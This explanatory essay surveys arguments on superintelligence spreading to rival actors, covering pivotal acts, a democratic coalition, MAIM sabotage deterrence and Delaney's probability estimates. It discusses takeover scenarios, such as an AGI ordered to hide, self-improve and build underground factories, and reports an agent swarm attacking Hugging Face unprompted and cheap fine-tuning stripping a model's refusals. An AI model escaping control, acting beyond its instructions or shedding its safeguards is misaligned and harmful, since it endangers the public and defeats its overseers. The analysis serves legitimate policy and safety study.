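# The spread of superintelligence to actors with different values, and whether it can be prevented

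## Why one safe superintelligence would not settle the matter

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means an AI system far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one, though several companies are trying. Much of the research on making such a system safe concerns how a single developer could make sure that a single system does what the developer wants. Even if one developer succeeds, the existence of its safe system does not by itself stop other states, companies or groups from acquiring a superintelligence of their own, and they may want very different things from it. The spread of a dangerous capability to actors that did not have it, whether they build, buy, copy or steal it, is usually called proliferation.

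The definition of superintelligence is imprecise. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) means a system that can rapidly learn to do far better than an intelligent person at nearly all intellectual tasks where "better" has a reasonably clear meaning and people are not already close to the best possible performance. This excludes noughts and crosses, which people can already play perfectly, and makes poetry a borderline case, because it is less clear what "better" means there. He also assumes that the system has considerable ability to act in the physical world. Since September 2026 the US government has used "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so an official text that uses the phrase may be about an ordinary chatbot.

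A trained AI model is a very large set of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Training, which produces the weights, is the expensive part. Developers measure it by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it took, and lawmakers set regulatory thresholds by the same measure. A latecomer who wants a superintelligence can therefore pay for the compute or obtain someone else's weights. Nielsen expects the first superintelligence to be extremely expensive and later ones to become cheap.

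The word "safe" also covers two different designs. An intent-aligned AI does whatever its operator wants, while a value-aligned AI has good aims of its own and keeps to them even when its operator objects. If an operator ordered each to help crush a peaceful opposition party, only the value-aligned one would refuse. But value alignment leaves open who decides which aims are good, and a foreign government might feel no safer with a machine that holds firmly to its own aims and takes no instructions.

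### Two dangers

People who call a rival's superintelligence dangerous may fear that the rival will use an obedient system for aims they reject, such as conquest or permanent one-party rule. They may instead fear that a careless rival will build a misaligned AI, which pursues aims its developer did not intend and takes orders from nobody.

Careless developers and hostile developers pose different problems. Sharing better alignment techniques would make a careless developer less dangerous but a hostile one more effective. A misaligned superintelligence threatens its builder along with everyone else, so the United States and China have the same reason to fear it wherever it is built. An obedient one mainly threatens people whose aims its owner does not share. Enemies might therefore agree to rules against careless development out of self-interest. They will find it much harder to agree on who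 may own an obedient superintelligence, because every developer has values that someone else does not share.

The two dangers run together easily, partly because writers use "misalignment" for both. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with the full range of human abilities, and about existential risk, or x-risk. It puts its case as an inequality between two probabilities:

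P(misalignment x-risk | intent-aligned AGI) >> P(misalignment x-risk | societally-aligned AGI)

The inequality means that catastrophe is much more probable given an AGI that obeys its operator than given one that follows values a society has settled on democratically. The left-hand side makes sense only if "misalignment" means a mismatch with society at large, since an intent-aligned system is by definition aligned with its operator. The essay also claims that the risk is higher if researchers solve obedience before they solve alignment with society. This is a bold conclusion, because it implies, on the essay's own premises, that most technical alignment research is now making things worse.

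### Herd's argument

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, the alignment researcher Seth Herd (2024) described how obedient AI could lead to disaster. He thinks people can solve alignment, at least in the sense of making AI obedient, but he wrote that he was not sure he wanted to keep helping until he understood what would follow. His argument concerns AGI that will soon be capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, so progress may accelerate.

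He starts from the claim that the first AGIs will take orders. Following instructions looks easier to achieve than having good values, and it is more forgiving, because if progress is gradual, the people in charge can notice and correct faults. Another reason is that people who run AGI projects like power and, almost by definition, prefer their own values to the average of humanity's. Even a weak technical case for following instructions would give them an excuse to build what they already wanted.

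The next premise is that the owners of the first AGI do not, or cannot, stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI. An action that did so is called a pivotal act. Herd doubts that an early system could do anything as clean as melting the world's AI chips with nanobots. Its owners would instead have to break into rival projects, sabotage their software, and run an elaborate monitoring system to catch new ones. Such a campaign could fail or escalate to nuclear war, and the owners might lack the nerve to try it. He thinks governments are more likely to try than companies, but an attempt by a government would also raise the risk of nuclear war.

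As the number of AGI holders grows, one of them will eventually tell an AGI to hide, improve itself and take over. Many people hope that by then other AGIs will have made the world's networks secure. Herd replies that an attacker could bypass the networks by setting up self-replicating factories underground, or away from Earth if necessary, and working there until it had weapons good enough to win.

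Herd's last premise is that whoever strikes first probably wins. He compares the situation to a single-round prisoner's dilemma with a growing number of players. In the textbook two-player game, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Over many rounds, the threat of later punishment can keep players cooperating, but a single round removes that threat. Herd concludes that the situation ends in disaster, possibly extinction or a permanent dystopia if a vicious owner gives the order while better people are still hoping for peace. He considers this scenario "frighteningly likely", though not inevitable.

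The comparison to a prisoner's dilemma is a little too strong, because a true one requires every holder to prefer winning alone to a shared peace, and many governments might not. A holder content to share does best to show restraint when the others do, and its only reason to strike is fear that someone else will. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and it has a peaceful solution if the players trust one another enough. A weaker form of Herd's conclusion still holds, because a single holder that prefers winning alone is enough to break the peace.

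This is also why the number of holders matters so much to him. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five holders independently has a 1 per cent chance of striking in any year. The chance that nobody strikes for twenty years is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. With fifty holders, it drops to roughly one in 23,000. Real decisions would not be independent, because fear of retaliation would deter some holders while fear of being second would push others to strike. But deterrence would have to grow stronger with every new holder to keep the total risk from rising.

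Herd offered some ways out. A small group of holders with similar values could carry out a pivotal act together. The nuclear standoff is a rough precedent for survival, though with only nine participants so far. A loose coalition of AGIs and their owners might monitor the whole world for new projects, possibly using encryption to preserve some privacy, though he did not know whether that was feasible. And if enough people come to believe the scenario, they may work to prevent it. He found none of his readers' suggestions workable. He guessed that the world could survive a handful of superintelligences under a few governments, though not indefinitely. He hoped that the first people to talk with a superhuman AGI would be alarmed enough to declare a global moratorium, enforce it with their own system and share the benefits widely. They would then use that system to work out value alignment and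 hand over to a sovereign ASI. To anyone outside that first group, the plan would look much like a rival taking over the world with good intentions. In a later note in *Seth Herd's Shortform*, he put more weight on governments, suggesting that the United States might work with China to slow proliferation if it saw the importance of AGI soon enough.

The sharpest objection came from a commenter who thought that Herd contradicts himself by saying both that stopping others is difficult and that the first to attack wins. To win for good, an attacker must stop everyone else from building a rival system, and that is a pivotal act. So either pivotal acts are feasible, or the attacker's win won't last because someone will build a new AI and displace the winner.

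This seems logically right, and Herd granted that the same capabilities serve both purposes. He answered that an act can be possible and still be bloody. Decent people hesitate to order mass destruction, or even to have an AGI hide and raise a robot army, while a selfish owner may not. The argument originally rested on the difficulty of stopping others, but after this exchange it rests on some holders having fewer scruples than others.

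The two premises can also be made consistent if sabotage is hard for the first AGI in its first months but easy for any self-improving AGI some years later, when there are ten of them. This works only if the latecomers catch up before the leader's own system becomes strong enough to act. Herd instead revised his prediction two days after posting, adding that the danger now seemed so obvious that the first group or groups to control AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act before the most dangerous systems spread, even at some risk. With that edit he gave up his second premise as a prediction, leaving his argument as a warning about what happens if the first holders wait.

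### Nielsen's argument

Nielsen reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a first strike. He imagines a doomsday cultist who asks an ASI to design a highly lethal airborne virus and help release it. His model for the cultist is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese group that had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, made sarin nerve gas and killed dozens of people. Nielsen points out that even if an aligned system refused, other people will build other systems. Militaries, many open-source groups and idealists who simply want the truth about nature will not accept a sanitised one. He considers the contest lopsided because "Understand reality as deeply as possible" is a clear goal with an objective target, whereas guardrails depend on a social consensus that shifts and that different groups define differently.

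Some evidence from present-day models supports Nielsen. In 2023, Anjali Gopal, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an existing open model far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents. The finding shows how cheaply a user can remove a model's refusals once its weights are public, but not that the user could then make the virus, which also takes materials and laboratory skill. Nielsen fears that an ASI would supply much of that skill.

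This argument rests on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the vulnerable world hypothesis, that there may be some undiscovered technology that inevitably ends any civilisation that finds it. Nielsen worries about an extreme version, a "recipe for ruin" that is also cheap and easy to make. He writes that "it is not control that fundamentally matters: it's the power conferred", because an ASI that sped up science would also speed up the discovery of such recipes, whoever owned it and however well it obeyed.

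Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as alignment work. It also made ChatGPT polite enough to be a mass product, and so helped to start the present race. Nielsen believes that much alignment work has increased the danger in this way, a conclusion that many alignment researchers dislike. The size of the effect is a matter of judgement, because nobody can observe how the 2020s would have gone without the technique. Nielsen does not want rogue machines either, and he regards alignment as one necessary part of a larger task.

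In a postscript, Nielsen writes that unless one organisation with an aligned ASI "rises to totalitarian dominance", other parties will build ASI too, and some of their intentions will conflict. The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes objected that such dominance may be the likely outcome. If the world is heading for a singleton, a single system or holder with no serious rival, then getting that one system's aims right is the goal after all. Nielsen answered that alignment would still be a subsidiary goal, and one that companies have strong commercial reasons to pursue without extra help. Byrnes has the stronger argument about a singleton, since very little else would matter in that case, but his argument is irrelevant to anyone who expects several superintelligences.

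*Which Future?* (2026) argues that one safe superintelligence would not protect a society from others, just as a good match does not protect it from fire. Societies protect themselves from fire with building codes, fire-resistant materials, alarms and fire brigades. Nielsen cites an estimate that the United States spent about $273 billion on this protection in 2014 and still lost $55 billion to fires. The weak point in his argument is whether a recipe for ruin exists. Nielsen finds it very likely, knows well-informed people who find it extremely unlikely, and admits that neither side can prove its case. Herd can imagine a handful of holders keeping an uneasy peace for a time, but Nielsen expects superintelligence to become cheap, and if it does, the number of holders will grow beyond a handful.

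### The present builders

The companies building the most capable AI systems in October 2026 are mainly American and Chinese. The American companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, and they have released many open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. A few others, such as Mistral in France, are some way behind. Officials in Washington and Beijing each see the other country's companies as the developers with different values. A government in Delhi or Brasília may see two foreign powers whose AI systems it will not control. Values also differ within countries. Nielsen notes that xAI tunes the safety features of its model Grok differently from the way OpenAI and Anthropic tune theirs, perhaps because its owner, Elon Musk, wants to change social norms. A country's actions can also change with how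 it sees another's intentions. In a forum comment, Herd wrote that most people who followed the matter believed China had not been racing toward AGI up to then, and that hostile American intentions would leave foreign powers little choice but to start.

People have proposed five answers to this problem. The oldest is for a developer with acceptable aims to build superintelligence first and use the lead to hold everyone else back. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal for states to deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Others want an international ban on building superintelligence. A licensing system would let some developers go ahead if they meet conditions that governments set and check through inspections. Finally, some people expect the technology to spread regardless and would focus on preparing society to live with it.

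## Getting there first and holding others back

The case for getting there first starts from the premise that somebody will build superintelligence whatever any one developer decides, so abstaining changes only who builds it. A leader also has options that a follower lacks, such as spending part of its lead on safety, offering rivals a share of the benefits in return for restraint, and trying to stop them if they refuse. The physicist Max Tegmark, who opposes this strategy, describes its supporters as a camp within AI safety who think superintelligence is inevitable and that their own group should therefore be the one to build it. A strategist in Beijing can make the same argument for China that an American would make for the United States.

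Supporters can also say that leading doesn't require recklessness. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a ten-to-one American advantage in computing power and estimates that the concrete rules safety advocates want would cost perhaps 1 or 2 per cent. The estimate excludes a complete halt, which most of its advocates want only if China halts too.

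### The pivotal act

The most drastic use of a lead is a pivotal act, which Herd doubted an early system could carry out cleanly. In "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on alignment, argued that such an act is necessary. He wrote that the world cannot simply decide not to build AGI, because the chips are everywhere and the algorithms keep improving. He expected several other groups to have a system able to destroy the world within a couple of years of the first. In his view, a weak AI could not stop them, so someone must use a strong one while few groups have it. He gave melting the world's AI chips as an example of roughly how much power the task would take, not as a plan.

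*Summary of "AGI Ruin"* compares a useful AGI to a nuclear reactor, which needs safety systems to avoid a meltdown. The main difficulty with the plan is that a machine that can shut down every other project on Earth can also destroy the world if its makers get its aims wrong. Yudkowsky expects them to have only one try at getting those aims right. He did not think any developer was close to doing so, and he has since argued for a worldwide halt.

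Yudkowsky mainly worried that careless developers would build misaligned systems that would kill everyone. But melting the chips would stop careful rivals with different politics just as completely. Whoever did it would then have the only superintelligence, so other governments would have reason to fear the plan even if they agreed about the danger.

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, objected that merely intending a pivotal act has harmful consequences. A company that plans to disable everyone else's computers gives outsiders a reason to build faster, steal its work or attack before the company is ready. It also has to recruit people willing to carry out the plan and build a machine that would override other people's laws and property. A fault in such a machine would be especially dangerous.

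In a sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch suggested that people who want humanity to change course should look for ways to spread the work across many people and institutions. He accepted that involving more actors makes coordination harder, but thought this approach might be more practical and would require less extreme risk-taking than a single act.

One reply, based on Yudkowsky's premises, is that Critch's process will finish too late if several groups acquire AGI within a couple of years of one another and governments need longer than that to agree on anything difficult. A defender of pivotal acts could add that giving up the intention to carry one out would reassure nobody, since rival governments cannot be sure of a company's intentions and will judge it by what its system can do. This second point is a good one, but it also supports Critch. If capability alone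 frightens rivals, a developer needs some way to show them what it is doing with that capability, which is much easier in a process that includes outsiders. The point about timing depends on how fast governments can act once they are frightened, and there is no close precedent for that.

### A coalition of democracies

In "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that democracies form an "entente" to hold the lead in AI. They would secure the supply chain, scale up quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from their adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually be better off accepting the same bargain than fighting a stronger opponent. This plan is far gentler than melting chips,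 but it would also end with rivals giving up because they could not win.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei described the danger that the coalition is supposed to prevent. He imagined 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027 and thinking ten times as fast as we do. He wrote that a national security adviser should worry, among other things, that a dictator or a "rogue corporate actor" (a category that covers companies like his own) might use this "country of geniuses" to dominate everyone else.

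By September, Amodei had decided that the leaders should slow down. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that they should do so because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. Under his plan, companies would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify it.

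The second step comes with a limit. As Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, reports, Amodei would let the democracies slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. The rule works like a budget. If the leader is L months ahead and delays itself by s months, it stays in front as long as

s < L

If the rival also loses d months, the limit rises to

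s < L + d

Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" for safety work. If the leader were nine months ahead, to take an illustrative figure, and delayed by eighteen months, it would stay in front only if its rival lost more than nine months, either by agreeing to slow down or because the leader held it back. This explains why Amodei asks for both a slower pace and tougher restrictions in the same essay. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he backs limits on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). But holding a rival back also makes it less inclined to agree to anything.

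His position on stopping did not change. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, and he proposed legislating speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He denied that Anthropic's strategy was to rush to build safe AI before others could build unsafe AI, and said that the company meant to lead by example. That may fairly describe how he hopes to influence other American companies, but it fits badly with his view of China, because he openly cares about whether China is first.

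Anthropic has explained elsewhere why it thinks a lead can be kept. Tarun Chhabra (2025), its head of national security policy, told a Senate committee that leadership depends on energy, talent and computing power, and that China meaningfully lags only in computing power. In two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic wrote that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up. If computing power is the one bottleneck, a coalition can focus on a single supply chain, which is much easier than stopping ideas from spreading. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it would profit from weaker Chinese competition.

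Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks what it means to lead. One country might have the best model while the other uses more AI in its factories, and a country with better benchmark scores still needs minerals, engineers and assembly lines to build drones. He also accuses Amodei of fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that China's AI will obey. This is a little unfair, because Amodei says that Chinese projects would run alignment risks, and that even if they avoided them China could dominate democracies militarily. Bauschard makes a stronger point when he asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength.

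Tegmark's *The AGI Entente Delusion* takes that doubt further. He argues that the strategy is fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests, whatever one's politics, because developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. If he is right, whoever builds AGI first will suffer along with everyone else. This is a decisive objection to racing before alignment is solved, but a much weaker one if the leader's system does what its makers want.

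Even a safe system would leave the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures look to another like preparations for attack. The magazine Current Affairs attacked Amodei's picture of good democracies stopping bad autocracies, and *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* quotes a passage that criticizes him for ignoring this dilemma and so making conflict more likely. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became durable. This is the most serious objection to the coalition, because it applies even if the democracies have good intentions and perfectly obedient machines. A larger American lead gives the coalition more time to work on safety, but it may also give China a stronger reason to act early.

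### What Washington and Beijing say

The Trump administration makes a simpler case for leading. A January 2025 executive order made it American policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's global dominance in AI. Its AI Action Plan, published that July, argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The plan also proposes exporting complete American AI systems to countries willing to join an American alliance. This resembles Amodei's offer to share the benefits, but the plan says much more about markets and standards than about spreading democracy. It does not commit the United States to stopping everyone else from building superintelligence.

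Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slower pace. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports his view that the United States must keep its lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei wants a lead partly so that companies can give up some of it to work on safety, whereas Trump treats any slowing as a loss. The administration has still taken some steps that Amodei welcomed. It agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and its White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, recommended outside checks on companies.

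China also wants to lead, and in 2017 its government set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In public, however, its officials mostly speak of equal access. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative opposes technological monopolies, exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and coercive measures that disrupt supply chains. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation.

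The Chinese press responded to Amodei more harshly. The Global Times, a newspaper under the Communist Party's People's Daily, called the proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" (quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). The newspaper is more combative than Chinese diplomats usually are, but its complaint matches the 2023 initiative. The complaint is also partly accurate, since Amodei does want to restrict China's access to chips and keep China behind.

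Chinese scholars have put more weight on shared danger. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs now at Tsinghua University, said at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that worsening relations between China and the United States were harming cooperation on the risks. In Beijing in 2024, the computer scientist Andrew Yao joined Western colleagues in a statement on red lines that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval. These red lines concern careless development rather than who should be ahead, which may be why scientists from rival countries could sign the statement.

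Amodei hopes to bargain with China from strength, but the two positions leave little room for a bargain. The law professor Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to use the threat of throttling China to obtain mutual throttling. A lead is useful in such a negotiation only if the United States will give some of it up, because China would gain very little from agreeing to slow down and stay behind.

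Nuclear history gives some support to Salib. In 1946 the United States, then the only nuclear power, offered to put atomic energy under international control but meant to keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. According to Falcucci's letter to the Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Amodei has pointed to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks as a model. But those talks produced their first agreements in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in nuclear missiles, so they are better evidence that equals can bargain than that a leader can dictate terms.

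Kumari writes that countries outside the contest could lose influence over the rules if Washington and Beijing see AI mainly as a race. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* recommends a United Nations process on verification and a body that could restrict the most dangerous systems and whose authority would not come from a single coalition. The states most exposed to biological and cyber risks would have a central role in setting the standards. This arrangement would answer the charge of self-interest, but a leader intent on staying ahead would have little reason to submit to it.

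### What holding others back would take

A government with the lead may want to keep every rival from catching up. International lawyers, who rarely use the phrase "act of war" today, would ask whether a measure it took against them was a use of force, which the United Nations Charter forbids except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. They would also ask whether the measure was grave enough to count as an armed attack, which would allow the victim to respond with force.

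The leader would first guard its model weights and research secrets and make distillation harder. It would then deny rivals the chips and machines they need, and would have to persuade the other countries that make them to do the same. Rivals would call this hostile, and parts of it might break trade agreements, but export controls are not generally a use of force. Most forms of economic pressure, such as threatening to cut trade unless a rival accepts limits, are not a use of force either.

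These measures can slow down a rival that can make its own chips, but not stop it. To do more, the leader must know where the rival projects are, so it needs spies, satellites and access to foreign networks. Espionage usually breaks the target country's laws, but governments do not normally treat it as an armed attack.

The next step is sabotage. Many lawyers judge whether a cyber operation counts as a use of force by its effects. Corrupting a training run might fall below that threshold, while wrecking a data centre's cooling system so that its machines burn could well cross it. The victim also decides how to respond, and may do so before getting legal advice.

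Bombing data centres or chip factories is a use of force on any reading, and so is a naval blockade. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression lists bombardment and blockade. The leader could claim self-defence, but a rival merely training a powerful model has not attacked anyone. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent a future weapon, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. Melting the world's AI chips would be an attack on nearly every country, including the leader's allies.

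A government with the means to take these last steps might still refuse. From 1945 to 1949 the United States had the only nuclear weapons and knew that the Soviet Union would want its own. Some prominent people suggested using the monopoly to stop the Soviets from getting them, but the government did not. Herd's worry that decent owners might hesitate therefore has at least one precedent, though an AI that offered a bloodless way to disable a rival might make the decision easier.

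The leader would also have to keep holding others back. If superintelligence becomes cheaper to build, the leader will have to watch more and smaller groups each year, in friendly countries as well as hostile ones. It will also have to watch its own companies and citizens, since a defecting engineer or a stolen copy of the weights could undo the effort. The bargain Amodei described in 2024 would make this easier by giving other governments a reason to help with enforcement. But those governments would be helping to preserve a monopoly they don't control, and they would have to trust every later government of the leading country as well as the one that made the bargain.

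## Deterring rivals by threatening sabotage

A state that is behind can sabotage the leader's project before it is finished, or threaten to. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) built a strategy around that threat in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD), and think it already describes the position of the United States and China.

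The argument begins with a state that sees a rival close to superintelligence. The rival may lose control of its system, which could kill everyone, or it may keep control and be able to disarm its enemies and dictate terms to them. Either outcome threatens the first state's survival, so it can decide to act without knowing how good the rival's alignment work is. Careless and hostile developers usually call for different responses, but here both give the state the same reason for sabotage.

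Hendrycks and his co-authors most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", their term for AI research carried out entirely by AIs. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year, and a six-month head start would equal five years at the old pace. They also think a developer who ran such a process at full speed would probably lose control of it.

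They dismiss a voluntary halt because militaries want the abilities that would trigger it and nobody could check that the others had stopped. They also reject an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which a congressional commission recommended in 2024, because satellites would easily spot the site and China would not wait for the result. The same reasoning applies to an American government that falls behind. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the same three men asked how the United States might reasonably respond if China took the lead.

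### The ladder and the rules

The mildest step is espionage, such as reading an AI company's internal messages or hacking its employees' phones. The next is covert sabotage. A rival might corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, and since training runs often go wrong anyway, the victim might not realise that anyone had interfered. A state could then escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them, and then to physical attacks on the same targets. The most extreme step is to attack many data centres at once or threaten things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary.

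MAIM's proponents also list the theft of model weights as covert sabotage, although theft leaves the victim's model intact and helps the thief catch up. It still fits the strategy, because MAIM is aimed at a state that tries to get superintelligence alone, and its proponents accept that several large states will have very capable AI. They argue that keeping out a superpower's spies would take years and drive away many of the researchers on whom American companies depend. MAIM therefore does little to stop advanced AI from spreading among great powers, and it may work better if their capabilities stay roughly equal.

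The standoff is stable only if each side remains vulnerable to sabotage. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 for a similar reason, and Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to agree not to fortify their data centres. They estimate that burying a very large data centre would take three to five times as long as building it normally and bring the cost to several hundred billion dollars. They also propose building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and having governments explain in advance what would provoke each level of response. Better cyberweapons would make states less tempted to use missiles.

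Rivals would also need to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs chatbots. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that could examine secret code on site and report only whether the facility was following the rules. They hope the standoff will hold until relations improve enough for states to supervise a slow recursion together and share the benefits, though they don't want it to last for decades.

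### Denying rogue actors the means

Threatening sabotage does little to deter a terrorist group that owns no data centre and may welcome a war. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore propose deterrence for superpowers but denial, which means limiting what an actor is able to do, for terrorists and small pariah states.

Denying other actors access to advanced AI would begin with controlling the chips. Sellers would need licences that record each advanced chip and its buyer, and inspectors would check that the chips stayed at their recorded locations. A chip could also calculate its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres from the time signals take to reach it, and shut down if it was in the wrong country. Companies would vet their staff and restrict access to model weights, while governments would agree to ban the open release of models with the skills of an expert virologist. For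 models that stay on a company's servers, filters and identity checks would let known researchers ask questions that are blocked for anonymous users.

Enemy states can cooperate to keep model weights from terrorists because neither side gains from arming them. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear and chemical materials. The choice between deterrence and denial is less clear for pariah states. North Korea's government wants to survive, so other states can deter it from some things, but its skilled hackers may be able to steal weights that those states try to protect.

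The two parts of the strategy also conflict. Companies would guard their weights well enough to stop well-funded terrorists but not the best foreign intelligence services. The weights could then also leak from any superpower that stole a copy. Hendrycks and his co-authors present denial as a way to gain time to stockpile protective equipment and repair weak infrastructure, and they do not claim that it will last.

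### Delaney's three claims

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separated the prediction in MAIM from the recommendation. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, casts the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, though he notes that Russia may have more reason to attack because it cannot otherwise compete. He reduces the argument to three claims and gives his confidence in each, assuming that the ones before it are true:

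1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 per cent).
2. China will respond with sabotage that delays American AI development by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
3. The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

If all three hold, the United States will not develop superintelligence alone. Multiplying the figures gives

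0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

Delaney also concludes that the safest likely path is for the United States and China to advance slowly together under a continuing threat of sabotage, so people who want a good outcome should try to bring that about. Someone could accept the prediction and still dread the outcome. He thinks the recommendation depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a delay would help with alignment, and how a future shared with China would compare with one dominated by the United States.

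Delaney describes the 25 per cent as the chance that these dynamics slow AI development by six months or more. On his own definitions, that chance is 42 per cent (0.7 × 0.6), because the claim about sabotage already includes the delay. The 25 per cent is the chance that the delay happens and the United States then gives way. The multiplication also leaves out the case in which the threat alone persuades the United States not to race, so China never has to carry it out, although Delaney recognises this possibility. The figures are one informed person's guesses, and if each were ten points higher, the product would be 39 per cent.

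### Seeing the project in time

China can act on its fear only if it knows roughly what American developers are doing and what their work will lead to. Delaney thinks Chinese intelligence is good enough to follow the technical work, and he expects the transition to take months or years, which would leave time to respond. But he points out that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Even if spies stole a training plan, China would still lack a reliable forecast of how superintelligence would change the balance of power.

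Peter Wildeford and Delaney had earlier objected that the United States and China were only months apart, so neither might gain a decisive advantage. But in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford granted that China would probably see total American domination as a threat to Communist Party rule. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answered that an intelligence recursion could turn a gap of months into one that nobody could close. Leading AI companies are planning for such a process, and a government cannot base its security on the hope that they are wrong. This is a good answer because the strategy only requires China to take the possibility seriously.

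China may not yet take seriously the idea that superintelligence could give one country sudden dominance. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, reports that most accounts of Chinese thinking describe a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. He thinks this view is also closer to the truth. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, with no single moment at which one country could impose its will on the rest. If he is right, the crisis MAIM is designed for will never come. Few people would want to rely on that, and Mazarr acknowledges that a sharp threshold would change the calculation.

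Hendrycks and Khoja also responded to the objection that governments lack the foresight to act. They argued that spies need little excuse to watch a rival's AI projects, and that military hackers prepare attacks on foreign technology even when the stakes are low. This explains why a government would have the tools ready, but it doesn't show that its leaders would understand the situation well enough to use them.

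It is hard to know what spies should look for. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argued that reliable observation is more difficult than the strategy assumes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) gives several reasons. A model trained to be better at programming will probably also be better at AI research, so a forbidden project may look just like a permitted one. Even developers cannot predict how capable their next model will be, and its abilities can improve considerably after training. A developer could also hand over research to AIs gradually, without ever taking a step large enough to justify an attack.

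Hendrycks and Khoja replied that fully autonomous AI research by a huge number of AIs is a usable red line, and that under most projections it would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They added that a threat can work without a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. If all other communication failed, an early act of sabotage would show the victim that it had gone too far.

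A state can deter rivals by being vague about how it would respond, but the example of a power grid failure doesn't resolve the objection about observation. A government knows when its grid has failed, even if its enemies can't predict its response. It may not know how much of a foreign company's research is done by AIs, and that can lead it to attack too early or too late.

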